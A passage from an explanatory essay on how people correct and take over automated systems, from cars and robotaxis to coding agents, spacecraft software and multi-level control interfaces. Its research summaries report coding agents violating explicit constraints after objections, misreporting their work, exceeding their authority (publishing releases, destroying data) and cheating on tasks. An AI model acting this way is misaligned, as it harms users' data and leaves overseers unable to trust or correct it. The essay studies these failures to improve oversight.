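| Having more time before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Having already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| Hearing an alert instead of only seeing one | 1.41 seconds shorter |

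At 120 km/h, a car covers about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds, and the extra delay from holding a device adds another 44 metres. Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time available, so takeover time partly measures how soon they think they need to act. A driver who takes eight seconds when there is no danger ahead might take two if a lorry braked. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where participants may expect something to happen. The figure for sounds comes from only a handful of studies.

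A quick first action isn't necessarily a good one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars whose drivers were supposed to supervise. They left out cases where the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged.

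Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision:

*time to collision = distance to the car ahead ÷ closing speed*

In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

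Drivers may have lost this margin even if they braked well. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second is 5 seconds from a collision. If braking takes a second to have any effect, the gap shrinks to 24 metres and the time to 4 seconds, even for an excellent driver. The result does show that a takeover isn't complete when the system disengages, but Wang and Zhou did not compare these drivers with people who had been driving by hand all along, so it is unclear how much of the lost margin comes from automation.

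### Advising a car instead of driving it

Robotaxi companies have mostly removed remote manual control on purpose. When a car's software can't choose an action with confidence, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path. The software still drives the car and may reject the advice.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report based on answers from seven American companies, found one clear exception in Tesla, whose staff can take control and drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo told the senator that some of its staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but that nobody had done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The loss of takeover is therefore theoretical for Waymo's remote staff.

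As with Ferrell and Sheridan's manipulators on the moon, it makes sense to leave the quick corrections to the machine, because a remote operator's response arrives late. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, a car going 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres between an event and the arrival of even an instant response. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

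Advice can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

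In this case the software had done the right thing until a person intervened. Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but this one didn't. The office asks whether the assistant held a US driver's licence, but the lack of one seems an unlikely explanation, since the Waymo staff without one work overseas and this assistant was in Michigan. The form of the question put to the assistant may matter more. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question can release the car at once, whereas a driver who sees the stop arms can act on them without being asked.

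Answers can also come too late. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and Waymo paused the service.

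Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time in February 2026, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute, which is plenty on a normal day. If 420 cars ask at once, the last one waits three minutes in traffic. The safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

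Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That seems sensible for dark signals, which the cars could already handle, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Outsiders can't judge how much checking remains, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene.

Remote assistance works better when the car is stationary and the problem is unusual. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A few seconds' delay did little harm there, and the assistant could do something the driving software was not built for.

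### Editing the same files as an agent

People who work with coding agents usually keep full manual control, because they can open and change any file. Browser agents often have a button for taking over. How an agent reacts when it finds that someone has changed its work is less certain.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks of repairing real software. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user changed a few lines and sent a message about the change, up to three times per task. The changes looked plausible but were deliberately wrong, and the agent could not complete the task if it left them in place.

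| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved with wrong edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The simulated user's wrong edits caused an average loss of 7.7 percentage points. In a control test with seven of the models, the simulated user made small helpful changes instead, and the average moved by only 0.1 points. So someone else's edits did not in themselves confuse the agents. On a set of longer tasks, even the two strongest models did worse after wrong edits. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8, though these results cover only 25 tasks.

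Tan and colleagues also examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's wrong code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with other wrong code. Telling the agent about an edit didn't reliably help. Three of the four models in that comparison did worse when told about the edit than when they weren't.

As a test of takeover, though, the scoring is awkward, because an agent that kept the user's code failed and an agent that overruled the user could pass. In a sample of runs, GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the user's last edit 90% of the time. That is the right result if the user made a mistake, but it would undo a good correction if the user had changed the code because the original task description was wrong. The autopilot at Nagoya also countered a human input that conflicted with its goal.

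The experiment doesn't show whether strong models can tell these cases apart, because it included no correct edits that contradicted the task. A better response in either case would be to keep the user's change for the moment, point out the conflict and ask. Tan and colleagues suggest training agents to seek clarification when they need it, instead of automatically accepting or reverting every edit.

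### People who would rather steer

Some people prefer manual control even when it takes more effort. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues studied people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot arm. The automatic mode required less effort, but people were more satisfied when they controlled the arm themselves. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked people with limited mobility about a robot that helped them eat. Participants showed no preference for partial autonomy over low autonomy, and those with milder limitations seemed more critical of the more autonomous versions.

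A preference for steering doesn't prove that people correct the arm better that way. But someone who steers every day stays in practice and knows where the arm is, and Bainbridge worried that people would lack both when they had to take over. A person who can press only one switch, or who tires after a few minutes, may not be able to steer the arm through a whole meal. An automatic mode then takes little away from them, and the energy it saves may let them step in by hand when the spoon is heading for their cheek.

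## Whether corrections last and damage can be undone

A correction can work at first but not last. The agent on the shared drive may leave the video archive alone when asked, then go back to it two hours later. People who delete files by hand can forget a decision too, but they rely only on their own memory. Other corrections come after the agent has deleted something, so the person also needs a way to undo the damage.

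### What developers had to correct

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, including some from SWE-chat. A language model searched the logs for misalignment, which the paper defines as a breakdown that a developer visibly objected to or corrected. A second pass removed claims that the logs didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

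The table separates agents that work inside a code editor, such as Cursor, from agents that run on the command line, such as Claude Code. Developers tend to work closely with editor agents and give larger jobs to command-line agents. An episode can take more than one form.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
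| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Some violations continued after repeated objections. One developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the settings of the system that stored user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing users' data. After the developer objected, the agent made another change that would have deleted the accounts again.

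Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment per user turn fell, while constraint violations and misreported work grew as a share of what remained. Violations may also have become less frequent, but if so, they fell more slowly than problems such as faulty code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than respect for constraints because correct code is easier to test for.

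In more than a quarter of the episodes where the agent misreported its work, it had also violated a constraint, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't. A developer who relies on such reports can't tell whether a correction has lasted.

Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.5% and unprompted in 3.0%, and the developer took over in the other 5.5%. The 9.3% is not a success rate, because developers complain about failures more often than they confirm that a fix worked. The 3.0% also understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because a mistake fixed before the developer reacts would not normally count as an episode.

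Misalignment was also more likely in a session if the previous session on the same project had it (51.9%) than if it didn't (33.6%). This could be because corrections didn't carry over, or because some projects were harder than others.

### Fewer objections on the command line

The higher share of constraint violations on the command line suggests that delegating more makes constraints less reliable. Damage also affected systems outside the project more often there, in 7.8% of damaging episodes compared with 1.6% in editors.

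However, there were fewer episodes of misalignment per turn on the command line (0.051, compared with 0.132). Multiplying each rate by the percentage for its setting gives a rough frequency.

| Per 10,000 user turns | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| All misalignment | 1,320 | 510 |
| Constraint violations | 430 | 250 |
| Damage of any kind | 120 | 40 |
| Damage outside the project | 2 | 3 |

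Developers on the command line objected to fewer constraint violations per turn than developers in editors did, even though violations made up a larger share of their objections. Damage outside the project was the only problem that may have been more frequent on the command line, and that comparison rests on about 15 episodes in editors and 34 on the command line.

Tang and colleagues warn that the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the contrast doesn't show what delegation itself causes. When they compared only sessions from the same source, the command line's share of constraint violations fell from 49.5% to 44.8%. The study could count only what developers noticed, and those who delegate more may notice less.

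### How an instruction fades

During a run, a language model works from its context, the text it receives each time it produces output. In a long run, the file contents, command results and replies that follow an early instruction can weaken its effect. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a file of formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging job. One model, Mistral Large 3, followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time.

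One possible reason is that each reply with the incident number adds a reminder of that rule to the context, while a reply without bullet points adds no reminder of the ban. The exact figures may not apply to other models or to more serious bans, but many limits people set for agents are bans of this kind, such as "don't touch the archive".

An instruction can also disappear completely when compaction summarises a long run. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and found that 19% of 269 earlier user instructions were missing from the summary that followed.

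| What the instruction covered | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The percentages are approximate, because a language model judged what was missing, and a different model put the overall loss at 24.5%. The pattern makes sense if, as Salle and colleagues suggest, a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, since it can continue without the ban. An agent can also recover much of its progress from its files. On the shared drive, it can check how much space is free, but nothing there records that the video archive is off limits.

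The loss grows with each summary, because a later summary can't restore what an earlier one left out. In another test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first summary and 1.9 after the tenth. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.5 rules, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These losses didn't explain why agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first summary.

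*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether losing an instruction changes what an agent does. The experiment imitated the OpenClaw case. An agent reviewed an inbox with instructions not to act until told to. After the agent's context was summarized, the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent never deleted anything without permission before the summary, but did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards.

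| Did the summary keep the instruction? | Sessions | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|---|
| No | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Yes | 25 | 2 (8%) |

When the user repeated the instruction right after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The experiment used a fairly small open-weight model, so the result may not hold for other models.

In a wider test, Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other ways of shortening the context kept only 17% of such instructions on average. That figure probably understates how many would survive in ordinary use. Two of the methods just cut text and kept almost none of the instructions, and many of the test conversations were stitched together from unrelated ones, which could make an instruction look irrelevant. When a separate program collected the user's constraints and added them to each summary, more than 90% survived.

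### Remembering a correction for the next task

A new session usually begins with an empty context, so a correction carries over only if someone or something saved it. Saved corrections could become an advantage of working with agents. Someone who deletes files by hand has to remember every month to keep the invoices, while an agent could save that rule once and apply it every time.

Saving a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built 19 tasks from corrections that developers had given coding agents in real sessions, and tested whether six models followed the same preferences later.

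| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No saved rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| All saved rules in its context | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus a checker that tested its work against them | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. The checker helped because it examined their work as well as reminding them of the rule.

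Zhou and colleagues then built a system that turns corrections into rules and, where possible, automatic checks. It also records where each rule applies, so that a workaround for one project doesn't spread to the others. On one set of tasks with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39% of the users' preferences with this system and 100% with no memory, while its task scores were about the same. A 39% violation rate is still too high for a limit such as "never delete the accounts". Denying the agent permission to delete them is safer, because it works even if the agent forgets the rule.

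### Putting files back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the state of the world. A program can always return the context to an earlier point, but it can restore the world only partly. If an agent has emailed a client, deleting that step from the conversation removes it from the agent's context, but the client still has the email.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes.

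| Class | What recovery takes | Example on the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Listing the largest files |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Moving a private file to the recycle bin |
| Compensable | Another action, at a known and limited cost | Buying extra storage that is refundable for a small fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or effort without a clear limit | Removing a colleague's access |
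| Irreversible | No action is enough | Sending a confidential file to a client |

A change can be undone exactly only if somebody saved the complete earlier state, the person undoing the change has the authority to restore that state, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

Programmers often meet the first requirement with version control, in which a program such as Git keeps the versions they choose to save. Coding agents can add automatic snapshots. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves one before each user message, and the user can then rewind the files, the conversation or both. But rewinding misses most edits by sub-agents and doesn't restore files that the agent changed by running commands. If the agent deleted a spreadsheet with a command, for example, the user needs another copy. A user who sees a "restore" option may reasonably expect it to cover everything the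 agent did.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. Suppose the agent changes one paragraph of a shared report, and a colleague then improves another. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the colleague's work every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's change when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The longer an agent's mistake goes unnoticed, the more new work there is to protect.

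A backup is also much more useful if the agent can't delete it. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach, as Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

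At PocketOS, the agent's command also affected the backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion made backups look unavailable in its interface. This may have contributed to the long uncertainty over whether the data was recoverable.

### Emails, payments and broken glasses

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may repair some of the harm. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel, both for the wrong week, it can cancel the hotel and then the flight, perhaps paying a fee. An email is harder to compensate for, because the recipient has still read the first message even if the sender apologises or sends a correction.

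*POLAR* (2026) describes a system, SagaLLM, that prepares compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents a system that records each tool call and looks for an action that compensates for it. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. This is risky because the actions with no known remedy include some of the most harmful ones. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible, which is safer but means asking the user about more harmless actions.

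*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a way to reverse earlier decisions or effects in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as payments.

Physical work is difficult to undo for a more basic reason, which is that there is no saved copy to restore. A computer can write back an earlier version of a file without retracing the steps that changed it, but a person or robot undoing physical work has to find a sequence of actions that leads back to the earlier state, and there may not be one. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf can carry it back, but it can't make a broken cup whole again.

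Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to physical state as hard to recover from. That seems too strict for a misplaced cup but reasonable as a default for a robot that may not know what it has damaged. Steering the robot by joystick wouldn't make a broken cup easier to repair, but the operator might have stopped the robot before it did more damage.

### How often the damage lasts

Most of the misalignment in Tang and colleagues' sample did no lasting damage. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and 0.07% involved damage that was hard to reverse. The logs didn't show the outcome in most of the rest.

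The 0.07% is 11 episodes. In most of them, the agent exceeded its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Five of the episodes affected systems outside the project. Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900 sessions, so a developer with ten sessions a day might expect one about every 190 working days.

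That estimate is very uncertain. The language model that rated severity agreed with the experts on only 64% of a test sample. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model, they reported only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, so the rate could be much higher than the estimate. The estimate is also low partly because developers often corrected the agent before the damage could spread. Agents that work longer without supervision would get less of this protection.

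A sample of public code repositories probably understates the risk elsewhere. Code is unusually easy to restore, since most of these projects use version control and a developer can often test a repair within minutes. Developers who agree to publish their logs also probably have more experience with agents than most users. The sample largely omits private company systems, where a mistake might affect customers' records or payments, and it omits damage that a developer never mentioned to the agent.

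Agents in other settings have many tools whose effects are harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools, of which 203 could change something, and provisionally classed 115 of those 203 (57%) as irreversible. The ratings are rough. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, only about half of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others rated the tool's effects as harder to undo.

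Baude's lecture notes were not in a code repository, and neither was the finished television season that an agent reportedly wiped from a production server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the deletion erased months of work and left the programme unable to air.

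## Interfaces that offer several levels of control

McCandlish's operators and people who can name only whole subtasks to a robot both lost fine control because designers had left out a lower level of command. If that omission causes the loss, a system that accepts goals, plans, steps and movements should avoid that loss. Several such systems restore much of that control, but they also require people to choose the right level at the right moment.

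### Three ways to turn an aircraft

Airline pilots have at least three levels of control to choose from. They can let the autopilot follow the route in the flight computer, turn a dial to give it a heading, or switch it off and fly by hand. If a controller tells the crew to turn 30 degrees right to avoid another aircraft, rewriting the route would take a while and risk typing errors like the one at Cali. With the dial, the pilot can start the turn within seconds while the autopilot still holds the altitude. The route stays in the flight computer, so the crew can return to it once they are clear.

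However, when the crew use the dial to hold a heading, the autopilot no longer makes the turns in the route, so the aircraft flies straight until somebody intervenes. If the crew forget a turn for one minute at 250 knots, the aircraft goes nearly eight kilometres too far. The crew also have to keep track of which mode is active, as the accident at Nagoya showed.

### Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA tried several levels of command on Deep Space 1, a probe that tested new technology. Spacecraft operators normally write a detailed list of timed commands. For part of that month, an AI program called Remote Agent controlled the probe instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the only goals in its mission profile were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Remote Agent made a plan, carried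 it out, and made a new plan if something failed.

Controllers were not limited to goals, however.

| Level | What controllers could send |
|---|---|
| Goal | New or changed goals |
| Plan | A complete plan prepared on earth |
| Step | A traditional sequence of commands, or a single command such as flipping a switch |
| Information | A correction to the program's record of the spacecraft, for example that a stuck switch now works |
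| Stop | One command that disabled the program |

A separate program stopped Remote Agent without needing its cooperation. It first cut Remote Agent's communication with the rest of the flight software, then shut it down. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, say this helped convince the project team that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

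The test began on Monday 17 May. The team worried when Remote Agent's search for a first plan went differently than in rehearsals, but the cause was harmless. The probe had a different list of asteroids from the computer on earth. Remote Agent then coped with a camera switch that the team had made to appear stuck, photographed its asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 am on Tuesday, controllers realised that it had not turned the engine off. Two parts of the program were each waiting for the other, a fault called a deadlock. The program had run about 3,000 times on earth without this bug, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission.

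A radio signal took more than 13.5 minutes to reach the probe and return, so steering it from earth was out of the question. But the probe was healthy and in no apparent danger, which gave controllers time to work through several corrections:

1. They asked questions first. The program's regular reports already showed that it was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. Controllers then sent low-level commands to learn more before doing anything that might change its state. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, reports that some of these commands provided clues to the cause.
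2. They stopped the experiment late on Tuesday afternoon. The engine shut down through a back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when it turned the engine on.
3. They wrote a new six-hour mission to cover the 30% of objectives still outstanding, and tested it overnight in about 10 hours.
4. They prepared a repair for the bug but did not send it, because the project thought it had not had enough testing. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and rehearsed what to do if it did.

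The new mission ran on Friday. A lost message left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state, but this caused no harm, and the run met the remaining objectives.

Different levels of control were useful at different points. Controllers who could send only goals would have had little means of querying a program that had stopped acting on its plan. But goal-level control made one correction, preparing a second mission, considerably easier than it would have been with detailed commands alone. JPL reports that this would have taken the ground team days without the program's ability to plan on board.

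This account comes mostly from people who built Remote Agent and hoped that NASA would use it again. It also describes only one fault, which happened at a convenient moment. If the deadlock had happened during a close pass of an asteroid, controllers might have had no time to ask questions.

### Calling a play

On Deep Space 1, controllers moved down to low-level commands because something had broken. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) wanted people to be able to change levels as a normal part of the work. They took the idea from a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, the players know what it involves, and the coach can add detail when it matters. For a machine to work this way, it must share with the person a task model that breaks each task into smaller ones. Without one, the same name may mean different things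 to the person and the machine, as "delay" did to some of Shattuck's officers.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned military aircraft. The operator must choose a type of mission, a target, a home base and two assembly points. After as few as five selections, they can press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the software. They can also open one part of the plan, such as the outward flight, to choose whether the aircraft fly in formation, set altitude limits, and specify details down to manoeuvres that the aircraft's own controls can carry out. They can still leave the other parts to the software.

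Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which people can combine. On the shared drive, they might look like this:

| Kind of instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | Free 50 GB |
| A plan | Delete old installers, then compress the videos |
| Something to avoid | Don't touch the 2019 accounts |
| Something to include | Clear out the duplicates folder, whatever else you do |
| A policy | Losing a file we can download again is better than losing one that somebody made |

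If a machine can't comply with one of the first four, for example because the operator has chosen a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, it has to report this. The operator can then correct the instruction before anything has happened.

The prototype accepted only plans and instructions about what to include, and only before take-off. An operator could not yet give it a ban, such as keeping out of a certain valley. Miller thought this would be a fairly small addition, but it is important for correction. Bans are also among the instructions that AI agents most often lose when they summarise a long run.

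In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, send robots to particular points, or do both, depending on the interface.

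- In the first experiment, the playbook interface led to more wins and shorter games when the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive.
- In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload.
- In the third, the researchers compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a play could go to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces did better with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

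The results with four robots are good evidence that offering only one level of control has a drawback. The opponent's behaviour is hard to predict, so people have to change their plans during the game, and the task therefore involves correction. However, the experiments measured the result of the game, not the corrections themselves.

With eight robots, people may have run out of time to choose. Suppose each robot needs a new command every 30 seconds, and deciding how to give it takes 3 seconds. With four robots, choosing takes 12 of the 30 seconds. With eight, it takes 24, which leaves 6 seconds for watching the game and giving the commands. If so, a flexible interface helps most when the person has attention to spare, which they may not have when things are going wrong.

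More choice can also make people less satisfied. Gombolay (2015) found that giving people more authority over who did what in a team that included a robot made the team work less fluently and made people less willing to work with the robot again. The study had expected people to prefer a middle ground between assigning all the jobs themselves and leaving the assignment to the robot. People also tended to take on a disproportionate share of the work. But the experiment concerned how to divide up work, and someone who is happy to let a robot assign the jobs may still want to stop it from doing a job badly.

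### Sharing a plan with an AI agent

Some AI agents offer similar choices. In Magentic-UI, the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, the user can edit the agent's plan before it starts. Redirecting the agent is easiest at this point because it hasn't done anything that needs to be repaired. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that plans to fix a bug but leaves out updating the tests. A user who sees that plan could add the missing step in one line.

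While Magentic-UI is running, the user can also pause it, approve or refuse a purchase without approving every click, and take over the browser and hand it back. Together with plan editing, these controls cover four of the five corrections. The missing one is undo, which depends mostly on the website. If the agent has placed an order, for example, the user can cancel it only if the shop allows that.

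Cocoa, which Kevin Feng and colleagues built for scientific research, shows a plan as an editable list in which the user can assign each step to the agent or keep it. A scientist might have the agent search for papers, choose the relevant ones personally, and then have the agent summarise them. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, people found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat interface and about as easy to use. Someone who does some of the steps also knows roughly where the work stands, which reduces the out-of-the-loop problem.

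When several agents work together, showing every step would overwhelm most people. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display that starts with the goals and shows the steps behind them only when the user asks. If one agent books a flight that clashes with an evening show, the display highlights both and suggests repairs, and the system pauses only the affected work. This would avoid the usual choice between stopping everything and stopping nothing, but Zhou had not yet tested the design with users. The design also relies on software to detect the clash, so a problem the software misses stays hidden behind a goal that appears complete.

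People who can edit a plan don't always edit it well. Gaole He and colleagues (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people could get involved in each stage. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary in carrying it out. But people tended to misplace their trust when a plan merely looked plausible. A plan's main advantage over a long record of actions is that it is easy to read, but a reader can't tell from "pay the bill" whether the agent will choose the right account.

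### Messages during a turn

Many coding agents now accept new messages while they are working, which gives users a level of control between waiting for the agent to finish and interrupting it. OpenAI made this the default in the command-line version of Codex, its coding agent, in early 2026. Pressing Enter sends a message into the current turn, while pressing Tab saves it for the next one. OpenClaw handles ordinary messages similarly.

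This makes small corrections easy. A user who sees the agent writing a test in the wrong folder can name the right one without ending the run. But the model doesn't receive the message until the agent next calls it. If the agent on the shared drive has just started a command that will spend ten minutes compressing the video archive, "leave the archive alone" may not reach the model until the command finishes, so the user needs a stop. An interface that accepts both messages and stops should make clear which one the user has just sent, since Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw show how easily someone can type a stop that the program treats as conversation.

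### How often to check

These controls depend on somebody deciding to use them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which eight people worked with three commercial agents. One agent let users take control of its screen at any time, but six of the eight said this left them unsure when to check. They could look away and miss an error, or keep watching and gain little from the automation.

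A simplified model gives a rough answer. Suppose each check takes the person *c* seconds, each step has a chance *p* of going wrong, and redoing a step takes *s* seconds. An error spoils everything after it until the next check. With *k* steps between checks, an error happens on average halfway through the interval, so the agent has to redo about *k* ÷ 2 steps. The average cost is

*seconds per step = c ÷ k + p × s × k ÷ 2*

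The first part falls as checks become rarer, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*best interval = √(2c ÷ (p × s))*

Computer engineers use essentially the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. If a check takes 30 seconds, each step has a 2% chance of error and redoing a step takes 10 seconds, the best interval between checks is √(60 ÷ 0.2), or about 17 steps.

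| Steps between checks | Checking (seconds per step) | Redoing (seconds per step) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 17 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Checking every step, as approval prompts require, takes almost nine times as much effort as checking every 17 steps, which is the best interval. This may be one reason for approval fatigue. Checking every 10 or 30 steps takes only about 15% more effort than the best interval, so the exact choice matters much less.

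People miss some of the errors they look for, but the model assumes they notice every one. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers. If a check catches an error half of the time, the error gets past one extra check on average, so the agent has to redo one and a half intervals of work instead of half an interval. The best interval falls from 17 steps to 10, and the total time rises from 3.5 seconds per step to 6. Even these figures are optimistic, because someone who missed an error once will probably miss it again.

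A more serious weakness is that the model counts only the time it takes to redo the work. If the agent permanently deletes the only copy of the accounts at step 4, a check at step 17 can't restore it. The model also allows longer gaps between checks for faster agents. If redoing a step takes 1 second instead of 10, the best interval grows from 17 steps to 55. That makes sense for a draft that the agent can rewrite, but not for a database that it can delete in nine seconds. People therefore need a check immediately before any action they can't reverse, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

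### A test of checks during the task

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model from people's behavior in the pilot. People first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the remaining steps. The model estimates the time for each part of this cycle and works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to check. The chance of error can differ between steps.

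In one small example, the first two of five steps succeed 70% of the time and the other three succeed 85% to 90% of the time. Once the first step has passed a check, the model checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. Checking at fixed intervals can't target the unreliable steps in this way.

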